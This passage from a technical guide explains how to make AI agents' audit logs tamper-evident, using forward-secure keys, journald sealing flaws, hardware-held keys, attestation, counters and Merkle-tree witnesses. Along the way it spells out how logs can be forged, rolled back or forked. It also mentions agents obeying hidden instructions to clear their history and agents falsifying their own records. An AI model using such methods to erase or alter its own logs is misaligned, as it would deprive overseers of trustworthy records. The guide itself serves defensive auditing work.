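The starting secret must be moved off the computer before the first entry, with no copy left behind, because anyone who has it can compute every later key. This limits the method's protection against the log owner. Ma and Tsudik assume that the logging computer behaves honestly until an attacker takes it over, but an owner can copy K₁ out of the harness at nine o'clock and rewrite the whole day's log in the evening with correct tags. An owner who decides to cheat only after the email has been sent is in the same position as the intruder at 14:45:10, provided no old key survives.

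The outcome for other attackers also depends on when they first obtain a key. A malicious package that reads the harness's memory at noon obtains K₇₅₁ and can forge all of the afternoon's entries. If the agent instead obeys a hidden instruction at 14:50 to clear its history, the agent is too late to alter entry 1,437 unnoticed. Whether a same-account attacker can read the harness's memory depends on the operating system and its settings.

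A key can survive an attempt to erase it. KennyLoggings has to write zeros over each used key, but Hoang and colleagues warn that a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, may remove such writes because they appear to have no effect. Their own logger overwrites the old key with the new one, which the program still needs, so the compiler leaves that write in place. JavaScript and Python move data around in memory, so harnesses written in these languages may leave copies of a key that the programmer cannot reach. If the computer hibernates, it writes its memory to disk, including any keys. When a key file is overwritten, a solid-state drive often stores the new version in a different place and keeps the old one for a time.

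Backups and snapshots can undo the erasure. A snapshot from 14:00 that includes the current key contains K₁₂₅₁. An attacker can apply F to it 186 times to get K₁₄₃₇, then forge the entry for the email and the entries around it. Restoring the complete snapshot also defeats the running tag, because the log, key and tag all match as of 14:00.

| Falsification after the break-in | One readable tag per entry | One running tag |
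|---|---|---|
| Change the address in entry 1,437 | Detectable | Detectable |
| Cut off the log after entry 1,436 | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Add false entries after the break-in | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Restore the log, key and tag from a 14:00 snapshot | Not detectable | Not detectable |

Only someone with the starting secret can detect anything in this table. An engineer can reduce the risk from snapshots by keeping the current key only in memory and turning off hibernation. But a crash then erases the key, so the harness has to open a new log with a new starting secret, and the auditor must decide whether the crash was real. Storing the key on disk avoids that interruption but lets every backup program copy it. A security chip can avoid both problems if it can hold the current key and prevent a return to an earlier one.

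### Sealing in the Linux system journal

The best-known deployment of this idea is in journald, the program that collects log messages on most modern Linux systems. Journald has offered "forward-secure sealing" since 2012, but it is off by default because an administrator first has to create the keys. According to *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* (Dörre and Ottenhues), journald replaces its key every 15 minutes by default and seals the messages from each period with that period's key. The administrator keeps a verification key on another machine. The key generator, which comes from *Practical Secure Logging* (Marson and Poettering, 2013), lets the auditor jump straight to the key for any period instead of stepping through the earlier ones, which number about 35,000 a year.

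If the harness sent its entries to the journal and the periods began on the quarter hour, the email's period would end at 14:45. A break-in at 14:45:10 would come too late to forge the email's entry, because the message at 14:45:07 would already have triggered the seal. The entry for an email sent at 14:31 could be forged for about 14 minutes.

Tying keys to the clock causes problems when the clock is wrong. Lennart Poettering explains in *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization* that journald can catch up if the time jumps forward, but if the time jumps back, the right key may no longer exist. A laptop that starts with the wrong time could have this problem even without an attacker.

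Dörre and Ottenhues found three flaws, all of which had been there since 2012. None of them breaks the underlying cryptography.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do to entry 1,437 | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-31439: the verifier accepted old entries sealed with a newer key | Change the address and seal the entry again with the current key | Merged in systemd 255 |
| CVE-2023-31438: the verifier accepted gaps between periods | Cut the entry off the end of the log | Weaker version merged in systemd 255 |
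| CVE-2023-31437: the seal does not cover the indexes used for filtering | Hide the entry when someone filters the log by program | Patch published by the researchers |

Because of the first flaw, sealing gave past entries no protection. The fix makes the verifier check that each entry's time falls within the period of the key that sealed it. The second fix leaves a small gap. If journald stopped during the last completed period before the break-in, for example because of a restart, an attacker can still remove the messages that followed the stop.

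The developers of systemd, the software suite that includes journald, never accepted these findings as vulnerabilities. The US government's database entry for the third flaw, NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, marks it as disputed. Debian's *CVE-2023-31439*, an entry in the Linux distribution's security tracker, lists systemd 252, 257 and 262 as vulnerable to the first flaw and rates it unimportant. This fits the researchers' account for version 252, but 257 and 262 came after the fix. Dörre and Ottenhues, who wrote the patch, say the project merged it on October 6, 2023, so Debian's entry is probably out of date. An auditor can check whether the installed version is vulnerable by running the researchers' published attack tools against it.

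Some Linux systems do not include sealing. In a Fedora forum thread, *Systemd journal forward secure sealing*, a user tried to create keys and got the message "Compiled without forward-secure sealing support." A CentOS package changelog shows that the code was removed in June 2022. A message from the same month, *are you using journalctl FSS consistency checks?*, says it was removed because it was old and required an extra cryptographic library. The developer who made that change also suggested dropping the feature from systemd itself, and in *deprecating Forward-Secure Sealing (FSS) in the journal*, Jędrzejewski-Szmek (2023) asked any remaining users to speak up. The project merged the two fixes a few months later.

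Ghaf, a security-focused platform that runs applications in separate virtual machines, uses sealing. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* tells administrators to copy the verification keys to offline storage immediately after the first start, but the command it gives leaves the originals on the host. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* also describes an hourly check that runs on the machine itself. This check can find damaged files early, but it needs access to the verification key. Journald's verification key contains the starting secret, so an attacker with administrator access who finds it on the host can recompute every past sealing key and forge the journal from its first entry.

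## Move the signing key into the operating system or security hardware

Erasing old keys protects the entries written before a break-in, but the harness still holds a current key that malware may be able to copy. An engineer can move that key into the operating system's secret store, a separate logging service or a security chip. If the key can't be copied, an attacker can't use it to forge entries on another computer, or on this one after the malware is removed. But malware that can request signatures can still get a valid signature for a false entry. So the engineer has to know, for each location, who can copy the key and who can request signatures.

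### Five places for the key

A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip, or an isolated part of the main processor, that follows a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. Apple's counterpart is the Secure Enclave, a separate processor built into the Mac's main chip or security chip. Windows stores a virtualization-protected key in a part of memory that the ordinary Windows system cannot read, even with administrator rights.

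| Where the key is | Who can copy it | Who can ask for a signature |
|---|---|---|
| File in the home folder | Any program the user runs | Anyone with a copy, on any computer |
| Operating system's secret store | On Windows and Linux, usually any program the user runs; on a Mac, programs that the keychain admits | Anyone with a copy, on any computer |
| Privileged logging service | An administrator | Any program from which the service accepts entries |
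| TPM | Nobody, unless the chip has a flaw | Any program that can reach the chip and meet the key's conditions |
| Secure Enclave or virtualization-protected key | Nobody, unless the isolation has a flaw | Any program on that computer that can load the key |

An attacker with administrator rights can usually get signatures in all five cases, unless the key also requires a fingerprint or password that the attacker lacks. The log's owner has administrator rights and can often provide the required fingerprint too.

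### What a secret store adds to a file

Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, keeps its MAC key in a file. According to Bernstein's guide, *HMAC-chained audit log*, the program won't start on a Mac or Linux computer if other accounts can read that file, but it doesn't check this on Windows. The guide also relies on keeping the key and the log in different folders. This protects the key from a sandboxed agent that can reach only the log folder, but not from ordinary malware in the user's account. For serious use, the guide recommends keeping the master copy in a company vault, but a helper program then copies the key into the same kind of file, where the malware can still read it.

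Windows programs can encrypt a key with the Data Protection API. Microsoft's *Windows Data Protection* explains that the user's password protects the master key used for this encryption. Normally only someone with the same logon credentials can decrypt the result, and only on the same computer, according to Microsoft's *CryptUnprotectData function (dpapi.h)*. This helps protect the key from a thief who has a backup but not the password, but it does little against malware in the user's account, because any process running as that user can have Windows decrypt the key, as Microsoft's *Some choices for encrypting data so that it can be decrypted only* (2024) explains.

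A program can add a second secret of its own to make this harder for other programs, but Microsoft warns that an attacker who finds that secret in an unprotected file can use it too. The machine-wide option described in Microsoft's *CryptProtectData function (dpapi.h)* is best avoided, because it lets every user of the computer decrypt the data. A developer might choose it so that a background service can read the key, but every local account could then read the key too.

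Linux desktops have a shared interface called the Secret Service, which usually stores secrets in GNOME Keyring or KDE Wallet. Once the user has unlocked the store, programs running under the same account can normally request any secret in it.

Macs come closer to separating one program from another. Apple's *TN3137* describes two keychains. The older one keeps a list of programs that may use each item. The newer one, the data protection keychain, grants access based on a program's code signature, which identifies the developer and reveals changes to the program. Only apps from the same developer can share items in it, according to Apple's *Keychain data protection*, so a malicious package from another developer can't simply request the harness's key. However, the newer keychain requires packaging that command-line tools, including many harnesses, normally lack. Background services that run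 outside a user's login can't use it.

The older keychain depends more on the user's judgement. AgentKeys, a tool that supplies agents with passwords and access keys, documents a test in which its stored login token was read with `security`, a command-line program included in macOS. The Mac showed two prompts, one for access to the item and one for its contents. After someone clicks "Always Allow" on both, `security` can read the item without further prompts. Any program in the account, including the agent, can run `security`, so those two clicks give all of them access to the secret. A harness written in Python has a similar problem, because the code signature belongs to the Python interpreter, which also runs other people's scripts.

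Even a well-configured keychain releases the key to the harness. Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave* explains that an app has to copy an ordinary keychain key into memory in plain text before using it, so an attacker who compromises the app may also get the key.

### A service that only accepts new entries

An engineer can give both the key and the log to a service that runs under another account, instead of hiding the key from programs in the user's account. The harness sends each entry to the service, which numbers and timestamps it, then appends it to its own copy of the log. The service has no command for changing or deleting an entry.

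Patchwork has a service of this kind, called a relay. The relay runs with administrator rights, keeps its own hash chain and stores its MAC key in a folder that ordinary programs can't read. Every 15 minutes it computes a MAC over the latest hash and the number of entries. Malware that took over the user's account 17 seconds after the email could delete the user's copy of entry 1,437 but could not change the relay's copy.

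The malware can still add false entries, such as a record of a second email to the correct recipient that the agent never sent. The service can check with the operating system which account sent a request, but the malware and the harness use the same account. So the service protects old entries from an attacker using that account, but new entries are only as reliable as the programs allowed to send them.

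Patchwork's harness sends entries without waiting for an answer, so it may not notice when one fails to arrive. In a stricter design, the harness would carry out a tool call only after the service returned a receipt for it. Patchwork also lets the user's programs ask the relay for a MAC. If the relay accepts any hash they submit, malware could rewrite the user's log and obtain a valid MAC for the new version. An auditor should therefore check the relay's own log, not the copy in the home folder.

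The relay also writes a "heartbeat" entry every 30 seconds, so a crash or a clumsy shutdown leaves a visible gap. But someone with administrator rights can read the key, so they can stop the relay and write the missing heartbeats later. According to Patchwork's threat model, such an attacker can change all local files, and a bug in the agent's software could let a tool call run without triggering the logging, leaving the relay nothing to record.

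### A key that cannot be copied can still sign a false entry

With the Secure Enclave, the signing key never enters the harness's memory. The harness calls the enclave to create a key pair and receives the public key and a handle for the private one. To sign data, it passes the handle and the data to the enclave, which returns a signature. Apple provides no way to import an existing key or export a new one, and the enclave supports only P-256 keys. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the enclave is designed to keep secrets safe even if an attacker controls the kernel.

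TPMs work similarly. The chip creates the key, marks it as not exportable and gives the program an encrypted package that only this chip can load. A virtualization-protected key depends on a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows that isolates a small protected system from the normal one. This approach can protect the key from a Windows administrator without a separate signing chip, but it relies on more software being free of flaws.

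None of this identifies the program that requests a signature. In *Secure Enclave Cryptokit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes creating an enclave key in a signed app and passing its handle to a second program. The second program could use the key even when it came from another developer or had no code signature. The developer concluded that any separation between apps probably comes from the keychain storing the handle. If a harness saves the handle in an ordinary file, any program running under the same account may be able to use the key.

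The handle appears to be useless on other devices. In *CryptoKit SecureEnclave private keys and extraction*, another developer copied one to a second device, which loaded it without an error but apparently couldn't use the private key. Both threads report individual tests, not guarantees from Apple, so an engineer should repeat the tests on the macOS version in use.

If the harness signs only the last hash of the day, malware can change the address in entry 1,437, recompute the chain as before, and have the enclave sign the new final hash. The private key never leaves the chip during this attack. The customer then checks the signature with the genuine public key and finds nothing wrong.

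The hardware limits where and when malware can sign forged entries. The attacker has to act through the computer that holds the key while it is running, and can no longer sign once someone removes the malware, whereas an attacker with a stolen key file could forge the log next month from another country. The protection is much weaker against the log's owner, who has the computer for as long as the forgery takes.

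### Narrow access to the key

On a Mac, the harness can store the handle in the data protection keychain, which releases it only to programs with the right code signature. This stops an unrelated package from getting the handle, but it doesn't help if the agent can cause the harness to log something false, or if malware exploits a flaw in the harness to run inside it.

To confirm that the user is present, Apple also lets developers require Touch ID, with the passcode as a fallback, before each use of the key. With 2,000 actions a day and two seconds per fingerprint, the office agent's user would spend 67 minutes a day touching the sensor, and would soon approve everything without reading it. Approval also doesn't prove that the user saw what was signed, because malware may control the description on the screen, and the enclave signs whatever data it receives.

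Fingerprints make more sense for a few important decisions. The harness could require one before it sends a contract outside the company, and record the resulting signature in the approval field. In the example, a standing rule allowed the email without asking anyone, so there would have been no such signature. Apple also lets developers block access to a stored item if the enrolled fingerprints have changed since the app stored it. Without this restriction, an attacker who knows the passcode might add their own fingerprint and use it to gain access.

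For routine entries, the best arrangement combines a hardware key with a logging service. Only the service can use the key, and it signs only the current end of its own log. Malware in the user's account can then submit a false new entry but can't get a signature for a rewritten old one. On Windows and Linux, an engineer can protect a TPM key with a password that only the service's account can read. An attacker with administrator rights can still take over the service and use the key, but can't copy it.

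This combination is less certain on a Mac. Apple says that protecting a key with the enclave requires the data protection keychain, which background services can't use. But developers in *Using Cryptokit.SecureEnclave API from a Launch Daemon* report creating an enclave key in such a service, storing its handle in the system keychain and using the key again later. A forum adviser had told them this wasn't possible. A product that depends on this method could break with a macOS update.

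Apple recommends a setting that makes the key available only while the device is unlocked, so an agent that kept working after its user locked the screen could not sign. Apple says that apps working in the background may need a less restrictive setting.

### What attestation proves

A public key looks the same whether its private half is in a chip or in a text file. Key attestation lets an auditor find out which it is. With a TPM, it works as follows:

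1. The manufacturer gives the chip a unique key and issues a certificate for it.
2. The chip creates an attestation key. The auditor sends a challenge that only a chip holding both keys can answer.
3. The chip creates the key that will sign the log.
4. The attestation key signs a statement that contains the new public key, its properties and a random number from the auditor.
5. The auditor checks the certificate, the random number and the property that forbids export, then saves the public key.

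After these five steps, the auditor knows that signatures from this key come from a genuine TPM, but not that the TPM is in the office laptop. An attacker could complete the steps with a chip in another computer, so someone trustworthy has to be present when the company registers the key. Apple's guide to enclave keys explains how to create a key but does not describe such a proof for an outside auditor.

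Software attestation concerns the programs on the computer:

1. During startup, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it.
2. The TPM combines each hash with the value already in a register. Software can add to this value but can't set it freely, much as in a hash chain.
3. The auditor sends a random number.
4. The attestation key signs the register values together with that number.
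5. The auditor compares the values with those of approved software.

This shows which software the computer loaded, but often only up to the operating system's kernel. Someone has to extend the measurements to the harness, its add-ons and its settings, and then approve new values after every update. Even a complete set of measurements doesn't show what happened after the software loaded. An approved harness may have a bug, or may follow a malicious instruction in a document.

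Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about workload identity, a method used mainly on servers in which a program receives a short-lived certificate after automatic checks. The certificate identifies the running process but does not guarantee what it will do next. They also note that anyone with a model's files can run many copies of it, so only a link to hardware can establish which copy acted.

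In September 2026, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggested attesting the gateway, the component that carries all tool calls. It would run in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can attest which program it loaded. The auditor would compare the program's hash with that of a published version instead of relying on the owner's claim that logging was on. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work and say that a compromised attestation key or a side channel outside the attested area would remain a risk.

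The gateway helps make the log complete, which signatures alone do not, but it works only if the agent has no other way to act. If the agent can run a terminal command that sends email, the gateway may record the command but not the recipient. The gateway would need to hold the only password to the mail account, so that every email had to pass through it. It also needs somewhere to run, and a developer can't put it in the Secure Enclave, which accepts only system software that Apple has signed. For many companies, an attested server would probably be easier than an attested laptop.

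*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a proposed internet standard, also combines agent records with attestation. It defines a common format for messages, tool calls and results, with a signature around the whole record. The first version, from February, was already meant to use the standard framework for remote attestation to produce evidence of how the recording took place. The format also lists the recording program in its own field, separate from the agent, so that an auditor can consider whether to trust that program.

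In the draft, Birkholz and colleagues write that a valid signature "does not guarantee the truthfulness of its contents", and that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Malware could also replace the recipient's address before the harness signs entry 1,437. The key attestation would be correct, the software attestation might be correct and the signature would be valid, but the entry would be false. Slides about the draft for a meeting of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, are therefore wrong to promise "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

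### Expose an old log with a hardware counter

A signature remains valid for the version of the log it signed, even after new entries are added. If an agent works until 17:00 and someone then restores the log and signature from 14:36, the signature still verifies. Restoring an old log like this is called a rollback. A hardware counter can expose it because software can increase the counter but can't decrease it.

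Suppose the logging service makes a checkpoint every 100 entries. It increases a TPM counter by one, then has the chip sign the new value together with the log's length and latest hash. The counter was at 500 in the morning.

| Last entry covered | Time | Counter value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 14:36 | 514 |
| 1,500 | 15:00 | 515 |
| 2,000 | 17:00 | 520 |

In the evening, an attacker restores the log that ends at entry 1,400. The auditor sends the TPM a random number and receives a signed counter reading of 520. The log's last checkpoint records 514, so six checkpoints are missing. If the attacker lets the agent continue from the old log, the next checkpoint will record 521, and the jump from 514 will still be visible. The auditor can't learn from the counter what the missing entries contained.

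The chip has to supply the counter value itself. If the harness writes "515" into a message and has it signed with an ordinary key, malware can get another message containing "515" signed later. TPMs have a command that reads a counter and signs its value together with data from the caller, such as the checkpoint's hash. The command should use the attestation key, because the TPM won't use that key to sign outside data formatted like its own output.

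The auditor also needs a reliable way to learn the counter's latest value. The auditor can query the chip with a fresh random number, which requires the original computer to be working, or keep the last value received. Saving the value on the same disk doesn't help, because the attacker can restore an old copy of it along with everything else. In a virtual machine, the TPM is often software, so restoring a snapshot of the whole machine may also restore an old counter value.

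Even a genuine counter can't expose every fork. While the counter stands at 515, someone who controls the service can have the chip sign two different checkpoints with that value. A dishonest owner could do this after every hundred entries and maintain two complete logs, each with correct counter values. An outside witness can catch this by accepting only one of the two logs. A value can also go missing without any dishonesty, if the computer crashes after increasing the counter but before saving the checkpoint. The service should record the restart, and the auditor should look for other evidence of the crash.

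A counter has to survive a loss of power, so the chip writes it to memory that wears out. The TPM standard lets a chip refuse increments that come too fast. If the manufacturer guarantees 100,000 writes and the log gains 2,000 entries per working day, increasing the counter after every entry would use up the guaranteed writes in 50 working days. Increasing it after every hundredth entry would make them last 5,000 working days, or about 20 years. Some TPMs can keep a counter in working memory and save it less often. After a power cut, such a counter skips ahead to avoid repeating a value, which leaves another gap that isn't a sign of tampering.

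Apple describes replay protection inside the Mac's Secure Enclave, and newer models have small counters that limit wrong passcode attempts, but Apple describes no counter that an app could use for its log. A Mac therefore has to send the log's latest checkpoint to an outside witness.

### Choose how often to sign

Signing in hardware is slow compared with hashing. A separate TPM chip commonly takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds per signature, depending on the model and the type of key. Apple doesn't state a signing time for the Secure Enclave, but says the enclave runs at a lower clock speed to help resist certain physical attacks. An engineer should time a few hundred signatures on the actual computer while the agent is running.

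The exact figure does not matter much for the office agent. In the table below, 26 milliseconds is roughly the time Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for preparing and signing a message in ordinary software. The other two values are assumptions for faster and slower hardware.

| Time per signature | Every entry, 2,000 a day | Every hundredth entry, 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 26 milliseconds | 52 seconds | Half a second |
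| 100 milliseconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 1 second | 33 minutes 20 seconds | 20 seconds |

Even a one-second signature takes only about 7% of the time between two actions, so this agent could sign every entry. A coding agent that makes dozens of tool calls in a burst might have to wait for signatures.

Whether signing every entry is worthwhile depends on who can use the key. If malware can use it freely, it can also sign all 564 replacement entries in less than a minute, at 100 milliseconds each, so signing more often achieves very little. If only an append-only service can use the key, each signature records the state of the log at that moment, and anyone can later check another version against it. If the service signs only after every hundredth entry, the email's entry isn't covered by a signature until 15:00.

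A mixed rule suits the example better. The service signs after every hundredth entry and immediately after any action with outside consequences, such as an email, a payment or a deletion on a server. The counter can stay on the slower schedule to limit wear. Birkholz and colleagues' draft permits this, since it requires programs that build a record during a conversation to sign at the end or at defined checkpoints.

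### Plan for flaws, lost computers and new keys

Security hardware has had serious flaws. In 2017, researchers showed how to calculate some private keys made by Infineon's TPMs from the public keys alone. In 2019, others recovered signing keys from Intel's built-in TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip by measuring how long signatures took. The manufacturers fixed these flaws in new firmware, but an update doesn't repair a weak or stolen key, so the owner also has to create a new one. Researchers have also shown that a Windows administrator could restore old, vulnerable versions of the software that protects virtualization-based keys. Microsoft has since released updates to block those versions.

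Some flaws in security chips can't be fixed. Researchers found one in the startup code of the T2, the security chip in Intel-based Macs from the years before Apple's own processors, and Apple can't change that code after manufacture. An attacker needs physical access to exploit the flaw. The M1 and later chips have a further check that should protect keys tied to the enclave's system software even if the first startup code has a flaw. An auditor should record the chip's model, its firmware version and the date it created the key, then compare these with the manufacturer's security notices.

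If someone loses the laptop, the hardware key is lost too, because it can't be backed up. An auditor can still verify old signatures if they already have the public key and a copy of the log exists elsewhere, so the company should register the public key before the first entry. The key is also lost if a repair shop replaces the main board or an administrator resets the TPM. On Apple devices, removing the passcode destroys keychain items that a developer has tied to it.

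If a signing key is stolen, the company has to stop trusting it. Birkholz and colleagues say that auditors must reject records signed after the date of the compromise. But anyone who has the key can backdate a record, so the rule only works if an outside party recorded when it first received each signature.

Replacing a key creates a break in the log that a forger could use. Bernstein's procedure is to verify and archive the old chain, install the new key and begin a new chain from 64 zeros. The new chain contains no reference to the old one, so an owner could leave out an entire archive and claim that logging began with the new key. It is safer to use the old key to sign a statement containing the old chain's last hash and the new public key, and to put that statement in the new chain's first entry. If the old key no longer exists, the auditor has to register the new one in person or through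 attestation, and should treat the change as something that needs an explanation.

Some computers have no suitable hardware. Apple lists the Secure Enclave for all Macs with Apple processors, Intel-based Macs with the T2 chip, and the 2016 and 2017 MacBook Pros with the Touch Bar. Apple's *SecureEnclave* documents how a program can check whether it can use the enclave. Containers and cloud sandboxes often lack even a store for secrets.

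When a protected key is unavailable, many tools switch to a weaker option to keep working. AgentKeys tries the keychain for two seconds and then uses a file. Patchwork uses keys that belong to the user if its relay doesn't respond. That may be reasonable for a tool that has to stay available, but an attacker who can cause the failure can force the tool to use the weaker key. The harness should record which kind of key it used and warn the user when that changes. The auditor should keep a separate list of approved public keys, because a forger with the fallback key can also write "hardware-backed" in the log.

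## Have an outside witness confirm that the log only grows

A hardware counter reveals when someone has restored an old copy of the log, but it can't stop an owner from keeping two logs, and ordinary Mac apps don't have such a counter. A witness outside the owner's control can help with both problems. It stores the last checkpoint it signed, which consists of the log's length and one hash over all its entries. It signs the next checkpoint only after receiving proof that nobody has changed or removed earlier entries. The proof is a few hundred bytes long and contains no entries, so the witness never receives the agent's emails.

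### Prove one entry, then prove growth

A hash chain is awkward for a witness. To check that the chain's hash at entry 1,500 extends its hash at entry 1,400, the witness needs all 100 entries in between, or at least a hash of each. A Merkle tree shortens the check. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define one for public logs of website certificates:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

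node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The first byte shows whether the input was an entry or a pair of hashes. Without it, a forger could pass off two hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

In an example log of eight entries, entry 6 records the email to the wrong recipient. L6 is that entry's leaf hash, and N(5–6) is the node that covers entries 5 and 6.

```
                  N(1–8)
              /            \
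        N(1–4)              N(5–8)
        /    \              /    \
   N(1–2)    N(3–4)    N(5–6)    N(7–8)
    /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
   L1  L2    L3  L4    L5  L6    L7  L8
```

The hash at the top, N(1–8), is the root. Suppose the customer has the root and the email's entry, and wants to know whether the entry belongs to the log. The owner supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes: L5, N(7–8) and N(1–4). The customer then does the following:

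1. Compute L6 from the entry.
2. Combine L5 and L6 to get N(5–6).
3. Combine N(5–6) and N(7–8) to get N(5–8).
4. Combine N(1–4) and N(5–8), and compare the result with the root.

If someone has changed the recipient's address, L6 will differ and the last comparison will fail. The customer doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

A consistency proof lets the witness compare two versions of the same log. Suppose the witness signed the log when it had six entries. The root then combined N(1–4) with N(5–6). For the log of eight entries, the proof consists of N(5–6), N(7–8) and N(1–4). The witness first combines N(1–4) with N(5–6) and checks that this gives the old root. It then combines N(5–6) with N(7–8), combines N(1–4) with the result, and checks that this gives the new root. Both roots depend on the same two hashes for the first six entries, so those entries must be identical in both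 versions.

The proofs grow slowly because each added level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold. Eleven levels can hold 2,048 entries, so an inclusion proof for the office agent's 2,000 entries needs at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes with SHA-256. Entry 1,437 needs all 11. A consistency proof can need one more hash. The owner needs eight hashes, or 256 bytes, to show that the log of 1,500 entries extends the log of 1,400. Sending a hash for each of the 100 new entries would take 3,200 bytes.

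### What the witness checks before it signs

C2SP, a project that publishes specifications for cryptographic software, has a standard protocol for witnesses. The protocol uses the checkpoint format from *Transparency Log Checkpoints*. A checkpoint is a short text followed by the log's signature. Its first line is the origin, a unique name for the log, the second is the number of entries, and the third is the root. For the office agent, the first two lines at 15:00 could be "firm.example/office-agent" and "1500".

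The logging service sends this checkpoint to the witness, together with the size of the last checkpoint that the witness signed (1,400) and the eight hashes of the consistency proof. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* prescribes the response:

| What the witness finds | Response |
|---|---|
| It has no log with this origin on its list | Refuses (404) |
| The checkpoint has no valid signature from the log's key | Refuses (403) |
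| The old size is larger than the new one | Refuses (400) |
| The old size differs from the size it last signed | Refuses (409) and returns the size it last signed |
| The size is the same as before but the root differs | Refuses (409) |
| The consistency proof fails | Refuses (422) |
| Everything matches | Saves the checkpoint, signs it and returns the signature |

The witness's signature is called a cosignature. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines it as a statement that, at a given time, this was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had observed. New deployments should use ML-DSA-44, a type of signature that should withstand quantum computers. Each signature takes up 2,420 bytes instead of 64. With four witnesses and 20 checkpoints a day, the cosignatures add up to about 190 kilobytes a day.

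For each log, the witness has to store only the latest checkpoint and the public key it uses to recognise the log. The witness learns how long the log is and how often it grows, which may be sensitive because it shows how busy the agent is. Some witnesses publish this information. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes one whose public statistics include the size of every log it observes. An auditor can use such statistics to check whether an owner has handed over a log that is too short.

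The witness must check the old size and save the new checkpoint as a single step. Otherwise, if requests to sign checkpoints for 1,500 and 1,600 entries arrive together, the witness could sign the larger checkpoint and then overwrite its record with the smaller one. The owner could then write different entries after number 1,500 and have that version signed too.

The logging service on the owner's computer should write its entries to disk before it contacts the witness. Otherwise, if the power fails after the witness has signed 1,500 entries but before the last 20 reach the disk, the service can no longer produce a matching log, and the witness will refuse every later checkpoint. Restoring a backup has the same effect, so the witness exposes a rollback even on a Mac.

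The witness can refuse a checkpoint because the old size is wrong even when nobody has tampered with the log. If the witness signed 1,500 entries but its reply got lost, the service still has 1,400 recorded as the last signed size. It can use the size in the refusal to send a new proof. If that size is larger than any the service has a record of sending, either someone has restored an old log or someone else is using the key. The witness can't distinguish these two cases because it identifies the service only by the signature on the checkpoint.

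A witness may keep a rejected request as possible evidence, but the protocol doesn't require it to warn anyone. The customer finds out about the rejection only by noticing that the version of the log they are offered lacks the necessary cosignatures.

### What a single cosignature tells a reader

In November 2022, two developers of Sigsum, a project that logs signed checksums of software, disagreed about what one cosignature proves. In *Meaning of a single cosignature*, Möller argued that it describes the state of the witness rather than the log, meaning that the witness has seen this version and can detect a later contradiction. Rasmus Dahlberg answered that it also describes the log as append-only, as far as this witness has seen. Dahlberg conceded that this is trivial the first time, when the witness has no earlier version to compare. A cosignature also rules out only the forks that somebody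 showed to this witness.

Möller replied that a witness that cosigns two versions does make a claim about the log, that the larger version still contains everything in the smaller one. A reader with only one cosignature has to assume it is the witness's first. After Sigsum added timestamps, Möller suggested reading a cosignature as three claims by the witness: it has seen this version, this version was the most recent one at the stated time, and this version contains every entry the witness has ever cosigned for this log.

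The first cosignature matters in the example because a witness that has never seen a log accepts an old size of zero and an empty proof. The owner could invent the whole day's log in the evening, submit all 2,000 entries at once and receive a valid cosignature. Only the cosignature's time, perhaps 20:00, would look wrong for a log that supposedly grew all day. An auditor should look for the earliest cosignature that covers entry 1,437, which would be from about 15:00 if the log is genuine. The witness may have kept only its latest checkpoint, so the firm has to save earlier cosigned checkpoints or, better, send them to the auditor as they arrive.

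Old cosignatures stay valid, so the owner could still hand over the log from 14:36, which stops at entry 1,400. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public directory of encryption keys whose first version had this weakness, because the program that reads the whole directory didn't check whether it had received an old checkpoint. The simplest fix was 15 lines of code that check the time on the cosignatures. An auditor can also ask the owner to have the log cosigned again on the spot. An honest witness that has signed a checkpoint for 2,000 entries will refuse to sign one for 1,400. If the log hasn't grown, the witness will sign the same checkpoint with a new time.

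### How a fork gets past one reader, and how a quorum stops it

The owner of a log can give the insurer the real log and the customer an altered one. Merkle proofs alone don't expose this fork. Each version grows without changing its own past, so the owner can supply correct inclusion and consistency proofs for both. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this gap in certificate logs and conclude that readers have to trust each log unless a further mechanism is added.

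One honest witness is enough if both readers require its cosignature, because it will sign only one version of the log at 1,500 entries. But a single witness might collude with the owner or be offline when the firm needs it. Readers can instead require cosignatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum.

Take a rule of two out of three. If all three witnesses are honest, each signs at most one of the conflicting versions. Two versions would need four cosignatures, and the owner can get only three. Now suppose that witness C is dishonest:

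| Witness | Version for the insurer | Version for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | Signs | Never sees it |
| B, honest | Never sees it | Signs |
| C, dishonest | Signs | Signs |
| Cosignatures | 2 | 2 |

Both readers accept their version, although A and B followed the protocol exactly. A two-of-three rule therefore fails with a single dishonest witness.

The owner does have to plan this fork early. If A and B have both signed the real version at 15:00, neither will sign the altered one, and C's cosignature alone isn't enough. The owner must therefore withhold the real version from B until the altered one is ready, and B's cosignature will show when the altered version arrived.

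If B and C are both dishonest, these restrictions no longer apply. They can sign any number of versions weeks later, with false times, without showing any of them to A.

The general rule follows from counting signatures. With n witnesses, of which f are dishonest, the owner can use each honest witness once and each dishonest one twice, which gives n + f cosignatures. Two versions need 2k if the quorum is k, so a fork is impossible when:

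2k > n + f

Requiring all three witnesses would prevent a fork even with two dishonest ones, but then any witness could block the log by refusing to sign. In a message to the Sigsum mailing list, Möller calculated the smallest quorum that still prevents a fork when every witness beyond the quorum is dishonest:

| Witnesses | Smallest safe quorum | Dishonest or missing witnesses it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
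| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
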